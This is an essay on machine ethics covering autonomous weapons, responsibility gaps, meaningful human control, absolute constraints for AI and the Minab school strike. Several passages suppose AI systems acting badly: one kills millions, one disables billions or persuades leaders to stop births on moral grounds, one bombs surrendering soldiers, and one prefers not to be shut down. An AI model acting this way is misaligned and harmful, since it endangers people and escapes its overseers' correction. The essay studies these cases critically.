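Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made the best-known case for the stronger condition in 2015. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove and that would not also apply to driverless cars. Strawser had earlier defended drones, which made him an unlikely critic of autonomous weapons.

Their first argument concerns moral judgement. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots?*, sets it out roughly as follows:

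1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if someone can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has respectable support from the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Even people who like rules need judgement to apply them. A soldier who knows he must not shoot anyone surrendering still has to decide whether a man walking towards him with raised hands and a rifle on his back is surrendering.

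The first premise has become harder to defend. Danaher pointed out that programmers need not write the rules themselves, because a machine can learn its own from a large set of examples. Today's language models work this way, and no engineer listed the principles by which they recognise a cruel joke. Someone could save the premise by counting a model's weights as a kind of code, but then the second premise would be false if the model judges well.

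The other argument assumes that the weapon decides as well as a good soldier would. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who fights in a just war and obeys all its rules, but kills enemy soldiers because he hates their race. They also imagine a sociopath who obeys the same rules and is simply unmoved by killing. They think it would be wrong to send either man to war, and they reason from there:

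1. It is wrong to deploy someone who will decide whom to kill for bad reasons or for no reason, even if he obeys the laws of war.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
3. A machine does not act for reasons, because that requires seeing some fact as counting in favour of the act.
4. So it is wrong to deploy an autonomous weapon.

"Wrong" here means that there is a pro tanto reason against deployment. Purves and his colleagues accept that a large enough moral improvement could outweigh it. They discuss a smart landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Their argument counts against the smart mine and not against an ordinary one, because only the smart mine selects its targets. The smart mine could still be better overall, because the ordinary mine kills children.

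In Danaher's example, a soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, insisting on the soldier would mean 150 more attacks on the wrong target. Few people would think his better reasons justified those mistakes. If the error rates were 5.1 and 5 per cent, the difference would be one attack, and the argument for requiring moral judgement might succeed. That argument therefore supports requiring the machine to be clearly better than a person, but it is hard to say by how much.

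The objection mostly does not apply to driverless cars because they seldom have to choose whom to harm, whereas autonomous weapons are designed to select whom to kill. It would still apply to the rare crash in which a car does choose.

The first step is the weakest. We may dislike the racist soldier mainly because we don't believe he will keep obeying the rules. Hatred is a good predictor of atrocities, and it is difficult to set that aside even when a philosopher asks us to. An army that knowingly recruits racists also insults the people they hate. Neither worry applies to a machine that has no hatred. The sociopath is a closer comparison to the machine, but we distrust him for similar reasons.

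### Whose reasons are they?

Michael Robillard thinks the argument describes a machine that could not exist. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he argues that if the weapon is a genuine agent, it can respond to moral reasons, and we should worry about whether we wrong it by making it fight. If it is not an agent, the people who designed and launched it made the decisions, and we should judge it as we would an institution, because it makes no moral difference whether a decision procedure is carried out by a computer or by clerks. His longer paper, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), makes the same objection to Purves and his colleagues. On his view, their second and third premises cannot both be true, because something that acts for no reasons does not decide anything.

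This reply works well for simple weapons. An officer who sends a missile to look for tanks of a certain model in a valley has a reason to destroy them, and the missile carries out her decision. But suppose the crew of one tank has climbed out and is waving a white shirt. Her reason for the launch does not cover attacking that tank, and she will never know about the shirt. A human pilot who saw it would have a reason to hold fire. The wider the range of situations a weapon may encounter, the more likely it is to encounter one that its user's reasons do not cover.

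The philosopher Linda Eggert makes a related objection to treating autonomous systems as institutions. She argues that the choice between "agent" and "tool" is too crude because autonomy comes in degrees, and a system may do some things on its own while people control others. She may be right, but Robillard could answer that the extent to which a system acts on human reasons also comes in degrees. His reply supports limiting the tasks these systems are given. Armies could use autonomous weapons for tasks such as intercepting rockets, where the commander's reasons cover nearly everything the weapon might do, and keep a person in charge of other tasks.

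Another reply is that people often kill for bad reasons too. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Only ideal soldiers, who always act for the right reason, would be better, and even then the lives that machines might save could justify using them instead. Young's preference depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose that a unit kills 100 people, 90 for good reasons and 10 out of hatred. A machine that killed the same people would be better in this respect only if 100 killings for no reason were less objectionable than 10 out of hatred, which people who share the reaction to the sociopath will doubt.

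The same problem arises when people kill from a distance. An artillery crew fires at coordinates and may know nothing about the people there. If the right reason has to be about the particular person killed, much of modern warfare already fails to meet that requirement. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins themselves ask, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, whether deontological concerns about autonomous weapons also apply to human-guided long-distance weapons.

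Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, tries to reduce the argument to absurdity. He imagines that nations agree to settle their wars by sending only machines into an empty zone and accepting the result. He argues that such a war is surely permissible because no one dies, even though the machines still act for no reasons. He concludes that Purves and his colleagues have identified a regrettable feature of such weapons but not the one that makes using them wrong. This does not follow, because their premises concern decisions to kill people, and no machine in Madock's war makes one. The example does show that fighting with autonomous machines is not wrong in itself, but Purves and his colleagues can accept that.

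### Moral receptiveness

Eggert gives a fuller account of what machines lack, which she calls moral receptiveness. A morally receptive agent perceives the moral features of a situation, can reason about how they bear on each other, and wants to get the decision right. Such an agent will find certain choices hard. Eggert thinks this difficulty is part of what makes a person a responsible agent, since a person who sacrifices one life to save others should recognise that something has been lost.

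Eggert does not think every decision requires a receptive agent, and it would be silly to require one for sorting recycling. Receptive agents matter most where a decision depends on what is just, as in criminal sentencing, or where it overrides an innocent person's rights for the sake of others. For such decisions, Eggert thinks we owe it to each other to rely only on agents who are able to want to do the right thing. We would not appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, even though many other people also judge badly.

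The comparison with judges is persuasive, but partly because a judge's role requires hearing people out and giving them reasons they can challenge. Nobody expects this of an emergency brake. Eggert treats the lack of receptiveness as a pro tanto reason against using a system, so a large reduction in harm can outweigh it, much as in the landmine example.

If a machine met her condition and had real moral understanding, an army might no longer have any right to send it into battle, for reasons like those Bradley and Saad give about Emma. Madock notices a similar problem in Robert Sparrow's argument that someone must be responsible for deaths in war. To be responsible, a weapon would need human-level moral reasoning, and it would then deserve the same consideration as a human soldier. But armies want autonomous weapons largely because they do not have to treat them like soldiers.

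### Rights without anyone to violate them

One person's right usually comes with duties for others. If a pedestrian has a right not to be run over, drivers have a duty not to run her over, and a driver who carelessly does run her over violates her right. If an autonomous car hits her, the car chose its action without human direction, but it has no duties, so it is unclear how it could have violated her right. Eggert calls this problem agency without duties.

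The obvious answer is that the developer or the user violated the right. Eggert accepts that this is often true. Her puzzle is about cases in which the system acted so independently that nobody can trace the harm to a human breach of duty. She considers three answers and rejects them all:

- *Bad luck.* The pedestrian is like someone struck by lightning or bitten by a shark. Eggert objects that people have rights not to suffer such harm from a machine, and that a theory should not treat their injuries as mere misfortunes that give rise to no claim for compensation.
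- *Violation without a wrongdoer.* Judith Jarvis Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. This would explain the pedestrian's claim to compensation. But as the philosopher Jeff McMahan objected, a falling boulder is not subject to any moral constraint, so it cannot violate a right.
- *Acting as if bound.* Engineers could program the car to behave as though it had duties. Eggert compares this to a person locked in a room who answers moral questions by looking them up in a rulebook. The answers may be correct, but complying with a duty involves knowing that one is under it.

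Eggert leaves the puzzle open. It looks less serious if the duty applies to the decision to deploy the car. As with the city's taxis, the pedestrian's claim is against the company that exposed her to the risk, whatever the software did. If the risk was unjustified, the company wronged her when it deployed the car. If the risk was justified and the crash was a freak event, nobody wronged her, but the company can still owe her compensation because it profited from the activity that injured her. Many legal systems already make people pay for some harms even when they were not at fault. This leaves open whether anyone deserves blame, which belongs with the debate about responsibility gaps.

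### The robot on the footbridge

In one famous case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Many people think turning the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is not, although each act kills one person and saves five.

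Pushing the man is commonly said to be wrong because the pusher uses him as a means. Eggert suggests that part of this wrong is agent-centred, because it lies in the pusher's intention and attitude. If the pusher were a robot with no intentions or attitudes, that part of the wrong would disappear, and pushing might become permissible. But if the robot may push, it is hard to see why people may not put it on the bridge. People could then arrange for machines to do what they may not do themselves, which Eggert calls perverting permissibility.

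The problem also arises in war. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys an arms factory and kills civilians nearby. If a pilot had done this, we would ask whether she was aiming at the factory and foresaw the deaths, or was trying to terrorise the population. With an opaque system, we may not know what it was aiming at, or whether the question makes sense.

Eggert's solution is to rely on patient-centred reasons. The man on the bridge has a right not to be killed to save others, whether a person or a machine pushes him. Engineers can therefore program the system to respect the claims of possible victims, for example with a rule never to kill civilians. That rule is stricter than the law of war, which permits some unintended civilian deaths in attacks on military targets. A weapon that followed it strictly could never attack the factory if a night watchman lived next door.

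A second response keeps agent-centred reasons but applies them to a different agent, the programmer. Someone who programs a robot to push people off bridges intends their deaths as a means of saving others, even if she is absent when the robot acts. This response fails only when the robot learned to push without anyone expecting it, and in that case deontologists can appeal to the victim's rights instead. The robot therefore poses little problem for deontologists who accept both kinds of reason. It poses more of a problem for those who think the wrong lies wholly in the pusher's state of mind, though they may still condemn an engineer who knew that the robot might push.

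### What language models have changed

Purves and his colleagues wrote before chatbots could discuss the trolley problem. By 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues had found that Americans judged advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. But the raters may have been responding partly to a pleasant tone. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

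A person whose verdict depended on the wording of the question would not seem to be responding to the moral reasons. But people are inconsistent too, and both studies tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, so it would be rash to infer a permanent limit from their results.

These results undermine the claim that a machine needs a complete list of rules before it can make moral judgements. They also suggest that models have something like the first two parts of moral receptiveness, at least in conversation, since a model can point out that a plan would betray a friend and explain why that matters. They provide little evidence of the third part, wanting to get it right, because a model might describe a reason accurately and then act because of something else. Researchers could test this by altering the stated reason and checking whether the action changes. If it does, the model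 acts on reasons in one useful sense. Purves and his colleagues could still insist on a conscious attitude towards the reason, but their objection would then depend on the philosophy of mind, and a licensing office cannot test for consciousness.

General-purpose models also make it harder to keep machines from making any moral decisions. An army can forbid a weapon to choose human targets, but someone who uses an AI agent to run a small business may leave it to decide how honest to be with a customer or whether to chase a widow for a debt. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine cannot be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes its own moral judgements. If so, a strict ban on delegating such judgements would rule out general-purpose agents as well as weapons.

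### Constraints that the system may never break

Developers who set aside the question of understanding still have to choose the rules a system follows, and the rules for people may be too lenient for machines. Eggert notes that we may excuse a soldier who fires in terror at someone harmless, but that excuse doesn't apply to a weapon, which feels no terror. A driver may also put her own life ahead of five strangers' lives, while a state that sets rules for every car has to treat its citizens as equals.

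In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for training advanced systems with absolute constraints, which hold whatever the stakes. He argues from safety, so his case does not require absolutism to be the correct moral theory.

He imagines an AI called Aidan that wants to kill millions of innocent people. Either we would want this too, all things considered, or something has gone wrong with Aidan. Suppose that beforehand we put the chance that we would want it at one in a million and the chance that Aidan is faulty at one in a thousand. Once we learn what Aidan wants, a fault is about 1,000 times more likely than the alternative. A ban on mass killing would therefore almost always improve Aidan's behaviour.

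Constraints might also stop a system that faithfully pursues a mistaken idea of value. Suppose the resources that keep 100 people happy could support a million artificial beings, each ten times happier. A machine that maximised wellbeing would replace the people. Engineers could try to prevent this by training it to believe that humans are worth more, but Barrington warns that one false belief leads to others. The machine might conclude that human DNA makes us valuable and fill the world with unconscious creatures that have it. A constrained machine could believe that the replacement would be better and still not carry it out.

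A third advantage is that the system need not be indifferent to being shut down. Designers have tried to build in that indifference, but it has proved very hard to get right. Barrington's system may prefer to stay on, but it has a duty not to interfere with its off switch. Finally, a system that learns by trial and error can explore more safely if acts such as running over a pedestrian are off limits, because it should never learn to avoid them by trying them.

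The difficulty is risk. A ban on every act that might kill someone brings back the problem of paralysis, while a ban only on certain killing would permit Russian roulette. Barrington's solution is to calculate how badly an act is expected to break the constraint and then round the result. Let each killing count as −1, and round to the nearest 0.001:

| Act | Expected violation | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
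| Drive to the shop, with a 1-in-10-million risk of killing someone | −0.0000001 | 0 |
| Take a 1-in-100 risk of killing someone | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Take a 1-in-a-million risk of killing 8 billion people | −8,000 | −8,000 |

The system chooses the act with the smallest rounded violation and considers other benefits only to break ties. It can therefore go shopping, but it cannot take the other two risks for any benefit if a safe alternative exists. The figure in the last row matches Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths. Ignoring all tiny probabilities would have removed that figure.

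Rounding also has odd results. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If it is the first, pulling the trigger will kill her but save many other people. If it is any other, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. He should not pull it in either case, because he would either break his duty not to kill or frighten her for no benefit. But if the rounding is coarse enough to ignore a 1 per cent risk, he should pull it, because he might save many lives. Barrington accepts that his absolutists break a standard principle of rational choice in such cases, but denies that this makes them irrational in any damaging way.

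Small risks can also add up. With the rounding in the table, an act with a 1-in-2,500 chance of killing someone counts as zero, but 1,000 such acts have about a 33 per cent chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as a system uses up its allowance. This is harder for a product that runs as millions of copies, because the copies would need a shared tally.

### When deontological rules become dangerous

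D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that training a system on a whole deontological theory, rather than just a few constraints, could be dangerous, even though such theories put so much weight on not harming people. His main worry is a very capable system that takes a respectable moral theory more seriously than its human supporters do.

Moderate deontologists often hold that the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a similar benefit. D'Alessandro applies this to having children:

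1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming someone, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting them.
3. Harmful acts are impermissible unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms.
4. The expected benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So it is impermissible to have children.

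The philosopher David Benatar reaches the same anti-natalist conclusion, but he relies on the claim that most lives are very bad. This version doesn't require lives to be that bad. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, even a life with five times as much pleasure as pain fails the test. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have taken similar reasoning further. Holding up a neighbour for a minute can change which child he later conceives, and so cause all the pain in that child's life, which means that if causing harm is much worse than allowing it, we should do as little as possible.

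Most deontologists would reject the second premise here. Parents do not ordinarily harm a daughter by having her, even though she will get toothache. D'Alessandro himself accepts a reply to Mogensen and MacAskill that limits the special reason against doing harm to acts that raise someone's risk of suffering. But a developer would have to build such refinements into the system, and philosophers have not agreed on them.

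A system that accepted the conclusion might refuse to help with fertility treatment. D'Alessandro describes two worse possibilities. First, the system might expect people to use it, or its later versions, to create enormous numbers of new beings, for instance by settling other planets. If it wanted to minimise its own future wrongs, disabling 10 billion people now could seem better than helping to create 10²³ later. Many deontologists would forbid this because they think we may not commit a wrong now to avoid committing more later, but several philosophers defend the opposite view. Second, the system might use permissible means to persuade people to stop having children. A very persuasive AI might need to convince only a few powerful leaders.

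A theory based on consent has similar problems. Nobody can ask a child for permission before she exists, so if imposing serious harm without consent is wrong, having her seems wrong. Contractualism rules out a principle requiring extinction only if people could reasonably reject it. Most people would reject it, but a machine that was certain of its theory could dismiss their objections as unreasonable.

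Some deontologists refuse to add up different people's losses, and D'Alessandro finds their views no safer. Some of them propose deciding whom to save by a lottery weighted by the number of people in each group. If the choice were between human extinction and the death of half of humanity, such a lottery would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

D'Alessandro argues that safety should take priority over morality when the danger is catastrophic, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. He does not think that safety always comes first, or that moral training is pointless. He also stresses that common sense and social pressure hold people back from acting on alarming conclusions, and that we cannot rely on this in AI. Language models learn from human writing and may pick up some of the same common sense, but it would be unwise to rely on that when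 everyone's life is at stake.

Barrington and D'Alessandro disagree less than they seem to. Barrington wants a few prohibitions on terrible acts, while D'Alessandro's frightening cases come from general theories that a system applies to everything. A simple ban on killing or sterilising people would block several of these cases. D'Alessandro considers this fix but doubts that it is easy. If the theory makes opposing birth the only way to fulfil a duty, and the added rule forbids opposing it, the system has contradictory instructions, and the problem of risk returns as well. This is a good reason not to add prohibitions to a theory that conflicts with them. It is a weaker objection to putting the same prohibitions on a system with ordinary, modest aims, and it hardly applies to taxi software, because that software has no theory of procreation for the prohibitions to contradict.

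### Models trained on moral theories

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) reports the effects of training language models on moral theories. The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful without regard for safety. It then gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests.

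They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. One was consequentialist and one deontological. A third, based on Aristotle's ethics, told the model to pursue its own rational excellence. The fourth, based on Aristotle's account of natural slavery, told it to serve humans and let them choose the ends. A larger model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite the small model's answers, and the researchers trained a copy of the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

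All four copies became much safer. The virtue-based model was the safest and the subordinate model the least safe, while the consequentialist and deontological models did not differ significantly. This is to be expected when the requests are for help with theft or bullying, which every serious moral theory condemns.

More surprisingly, copies whose safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts also became safer on kinds of request that the researchers had removed from the training examples. Even the worst of them gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The ranking also changed. Among the models trained only on harassment, the consequentialist one was clearly the safest. On misinformation, however, the narrowly trained consequentialist model did worse than its deontological and virtue-based counterparts.

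The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements, such as the claim that people should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. Training on the consequentialist constitution made the models' answers more utilitarian and less deontological, and the deontological training had the opposite effect. So a few hundred examples of how to refuse a bully seem to have taught the models part of a moral outlook. The results were less clear for the subordinate model, which hedged a great deal, and for the virtue-based one, because the original model already agreed with most of the statements about virtue.

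Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should test how well a model's moral outlook carries over to unfamiliar cases, as well as how safe the model is on familiar ones. That seems right, and it matters for deployment because users will always find situations that the training left out. But a model's agreement with a statement is weak evidence of how it will act, and a small chatbot cannot attempt the kind of disaster that D'Alessandro fears. The first and last articles of the deontological constitution are also in tension, since the first forbids breaking a constraint for the sake of good outcomes and the last allows exceptions in catastrophes. The safety test did not examine which one the model would follow.

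The leading companies do not train their models on a single moral theory. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that faithfulness to what people intend is now the foundation, alongside avoiding harm, honesty, human agency and care. The models should use judgement where their instructions run out, within some firm limits set by OpenAI. The company is also looking for ways to teach them why the principles matter.

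The firm limits resemble Barrington's constraints, while the reliance on judgement reflects McDowell's point that no code covers every case. OpenAI is thus asking its models for the judgement that Purves and his colleagues thought machines could not have. In the June experiment, the most deferential constitution produced the least safe model, which may make the emphasis on human intent look risky, but that constitution had no list of firm prohibitions. A regulator can learn from the document what OpenAI is aiming for. To decide whether a model is fit to act alone, she would also need to know how often it crosses the firm limits when a user or the task gives it a strong reason to.

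## Must someone be answerable for what the system does?

If a company's driverless car injures a pedestrian, the company may owe her compensation even if nobody wronged her. Her family may also want to know whose fault it was. Some philosophers think that if it was nobody's fault, the car should not have been on the road. They use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which we cannot fairly hold any person morally responsible.

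### Matthias's gap and Sparrow's limit

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. If you burn down your house while using a candle in the normal way, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A machine that keeps learning after its sale can act in ways that neither its maker nor its user controls. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The maker did not program the gallop and the parents did not ask for it. Engineers cannot remove all such mistakes in advance, because the machine learns by trial and error.

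Matthias did not propose a ban. He thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines and wanted morality and law to adapt to them. It was Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, who turned the gap into a limit on deployment. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is unclear whom to try here. His argument runs roughly as follows:

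1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold people responsible for what they could neither control nor predict.
3. The designers and commanders of a sufficiently autonomous weapon can neither control nor predict whom it attacks.
4. We cannot hold the weapon itself responsible, because punishment requires suffering and the weapon cannot suffer.
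5. So there is nobody whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow thinks the designers are no more responsible for what an autonomous weapon does than parents are for what their children do after leaving home. He accepts that a commander who fires artillery is responsible for shells that go astray, and he says the same of the cruise missiles of 2007. But he thinks holding the commander responsible becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, not to every weapon that might do so in a freak accident.

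Sparrow's closest comparison for autonomous weapons is child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to answer for what they do. The comparison helps his case less than he suggests, because we do blame the adults who send children to fight. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using child soldiers. Sparrow could reply that Lubanga's crime was using child soldiers at all, and that he wants us to see any use of autonomous weapons the same way.

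### Blame or an explanation

Without the first premise, Sparrow's argument would show only that autonomous weapons create problems for courts. The general version of this premise, which Eggert calls the accountability condition, is that deploying an autonomous system is permissible only if someone can be held accountable for the harm it does.

Sparrow defends his premise on deontological and consequentialist grounds. He thinks that if nobody will answer for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also expects more war crimes if nobody can prosecute them. The consequentialist ground allows exceptions, since a weapon that very rarely caused war crimes might be acceptable even if nobody could be tried for them. The deontological ground is firmer, but what it requires is less clear.

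If a well-tested vaccine kills one person in a million through an unforeseeable reaction, nobody deserves blame for those deaths, and few people would conclude that doctors should not have used it. But the officials who approved the vaccine can explain to a bereaved family what they knew and why they thought it safe enough. Matthias mentions both kinds of responsibility. A responsible person may be someone who should explain her intentions and beliefs, or someone whom others may rightly resent or praise.

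The accountability condition is plausible if it requires only an explanation, but the company behind a driverless taxi can usually provide one. Requiring someone to blame makes the condition much harder to meet and seems to rule out the vaccine too. Sparrow might answer that deliberate killing requires more than an explanation, which would limit his argument to weapons.

The philosopher Elke Schwarz also thinks of responsibility as answering to people. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she complains that debates about "responsible AI" have become debates about legal compliance. She thinks the responsibility gap remains open despite all scholars have written about it.

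### Ways to close the gap

Eggert replies that someone can owe the victims compensation without being to blame, as in the pedestrian's case. Governments already pay on this basis. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. The payment did not punish anyone or acknowledge that anyone had done wrong, which many bereaved families want most. Compensation can also fail to deter companies from taking risks. If a company saves $50 million by skipping a year of tests and expects to pay victims $30 million, the payments alone give it no reason to do the tests.

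Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check" for whatever a military robot does, even if nothing else connects them to a particular killing. This would partly answer Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the commander, because the person would have volunteered. It would also give someone powerful a strong reason to ask how well the robot works. But agreeing to take the blame does not make anyone blameworthy, just as a father who offers to serve his son's prison sentence is not guilty of the crime. An army might also always find a willing colonel close to retirement, who would have little to lose by signing.

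A more promising reply is that the people who deploy a dangerous system are often at fault. A commander who knows that a weapon may attack surrendering soldiers and sends it anyway may be reckless, and one who doesn't know but should have found out is negligent. Neither has to predict the particular attack to be at fault. Matthias overstates the importance of unpredictability, since a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is at fault even if she couldn't predict which child she would hit.

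This still leaves cases in which everyone took proper care. Suppose an air-defence system has a one-in-100,000 chance per launch of hitting an airliner, and that without it an enemy would destroy a city. If it hits an airliner, the people who deployed it were neither reckless nor negligent. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) separates responsibility from blame. The people who delegate a task to a machine, including the user who switches it on and the engineers and officials who approved it for the task, remain responsible for the harm it does, even after they lose control of it. They are also to blame if they were careless or if their purpose did not justify the risk. On this view, the army is responsible for the airliner's destruction but may not be to blame. That is enough if the accountability condition requires someone who must explain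 the decision. A critic who thinks it requires someone to blame will say that Porter's distinction leaves the gap open.

Robillard also aims his comparison of autonomous systems with institutions at Sparrow, whose argument he rejects in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. Armies, banks and hospitals already do harm that no individual decided on, and we do not usually conclude that they should close. Besides Eggert's objection that autonomy comes in degrees, a practical worry is that institutions are good at avoiding blame. If 500 people each contributed a little to a wrongful killing, each can say, perhaps truthfully, that it would have happened anyway. Riesen counted the spreading of guilt as an advantage of autonomous weapons, but it may mean that nobody ever answers to the victim's family. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command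 can settle who is responsible for what a robot does. The chain of command helps because it assigns each decision to an officer, provided that more senior officers are willing to enforce it.

### A hundred deaths or sixty

In the earlier example, human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, and driverless cars would kill 60. Someone answers for each death caused by a human driver, in court if necessary. If none of the replies above works completely, nobody would answer for the deaths caused by driverless cars. Eggert calls this a conflict between reducing harm and rectifying it.

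Choosing the human drivers means letting 40 more people die each year so that someone can answer for their deaths. This looks perverse. We want redress for wrongful deaths only because the victims had a right not to be killed, so it makes little sense to protect that right less well in order to respond better when someone violates it. Eggert calls the preference "fetishistic". Most residents would surely reject it if asked beforehand, since staying alive matters more to them than a good chance of justice after their death.

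We can also ask how much worse a death would have to be because nobody answers for it. If it is worse by a fraction *a*, the driverless cars are the worse option only if

60 × (1 + *a*) > 100

so *a* has to be more than two-thirds. It is hard to believe that a death is two-thirds worse because nobody is to blame for it. But if the cars killed 98 people instead of 60, *a* would only have to exceed about 2 per cent, which is easier to accept. Answerability can therefore decide a close case.

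Answerability also has a consequentialist value that the figures for one year leave out. Suppose deaths under human driving fall by 10 per cent a year from 100, because courts and investigators keep finding out what went wrong, while deaths from driverless cars stay at 60 a year because nobody has to find out. Human driving becomes safer in the sixth year, and by the end of the twelfth it has caused 718 deaths in total, against 720 for the driverless cars. But learning from accidents requires an investigation and a reason to act on its findings, and often does not require blaming anyone. Air-accident investigators avoid assigning blame so that pilots will tell them the truth.

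In practice, a region seldom has to choose between answerability and saving lives. It could license the cars on condition that the company keeps records of every crash, gives them to an independent investigator and pays the victims. This would preserve most of what is valuable about answerability and still save the 40 lives. If a company refused these terms, the region would have good reason to doubt its figures.

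Sparrow could object that war is different, because an army can often choose not to attack. If the options are 100 unlawful deaths, 60 or none, he can say the army should choose none. This objection is strong when the army is the aggressor, but weak when a country has to defend itself and will kill some civilians whichever weapons it uses.

### What would count as human control?

The usual proposal for preventing responsibility gaps is to keep the system under meaningful human control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say exactly what this requires. They built on the same theory of control that Matthias had used, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and proposed two conditions:

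- *Tracking.* The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- *Tracing.* It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A driverless taxi that reliably brakes for pedestrians responds to a reason its makers care about. If an engineer at the company also understands the taxi's limits and accepts that she must answer for them, the taxi can meet both conditions.

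Conversely, a person can approve every action without having meaningful control. An officer might have 20 seconds to accept or reject each target on a screen. She sees a label and a percentage, cannot check where either came from, and knows that her superiors will ask questions if she rejects too many. If the label is wrong, the system will attack the wrong people with her approval. Her name is on the order, but she may not understand the system well enough to meet the tracing condition. Sparrow raised this problem in 2007, when he asked whether a fighter pilot is still responsible for a mistake if software has told him which aircraft are hostile.

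The tracing condition also has a weakness, because an army can satisfy it by training one officer thoroughly and making her responsible for more than she can supervise. She is there mainly to take the blame unless she also has the time and authority to stop an attack.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other counts range from about 150 to 175. American forces were using the Maven Smart System to help choose targets. This Palantir software combines intelligence from many sources and recommends what to strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven also helped choose the weapons.

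The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), a wall separated the school from the base by 2016, and recent satellite images clearly showed painted walls and play areas. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites media reports that an American database still listed the building as military and that the entry passed into Maven without anyone checking it.

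Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that old intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, but its headline makes AI sound like the only cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

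Much remains unknown, including who approved the target, how long they had and what Maven showed them. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision, but he did not take part in the inquiry. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In March, months before Bloomberg's report, the Asser Institute thought Claude was unlikely to be the main cause and pointed to human error. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive has admitted not knowing whether or how the military used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

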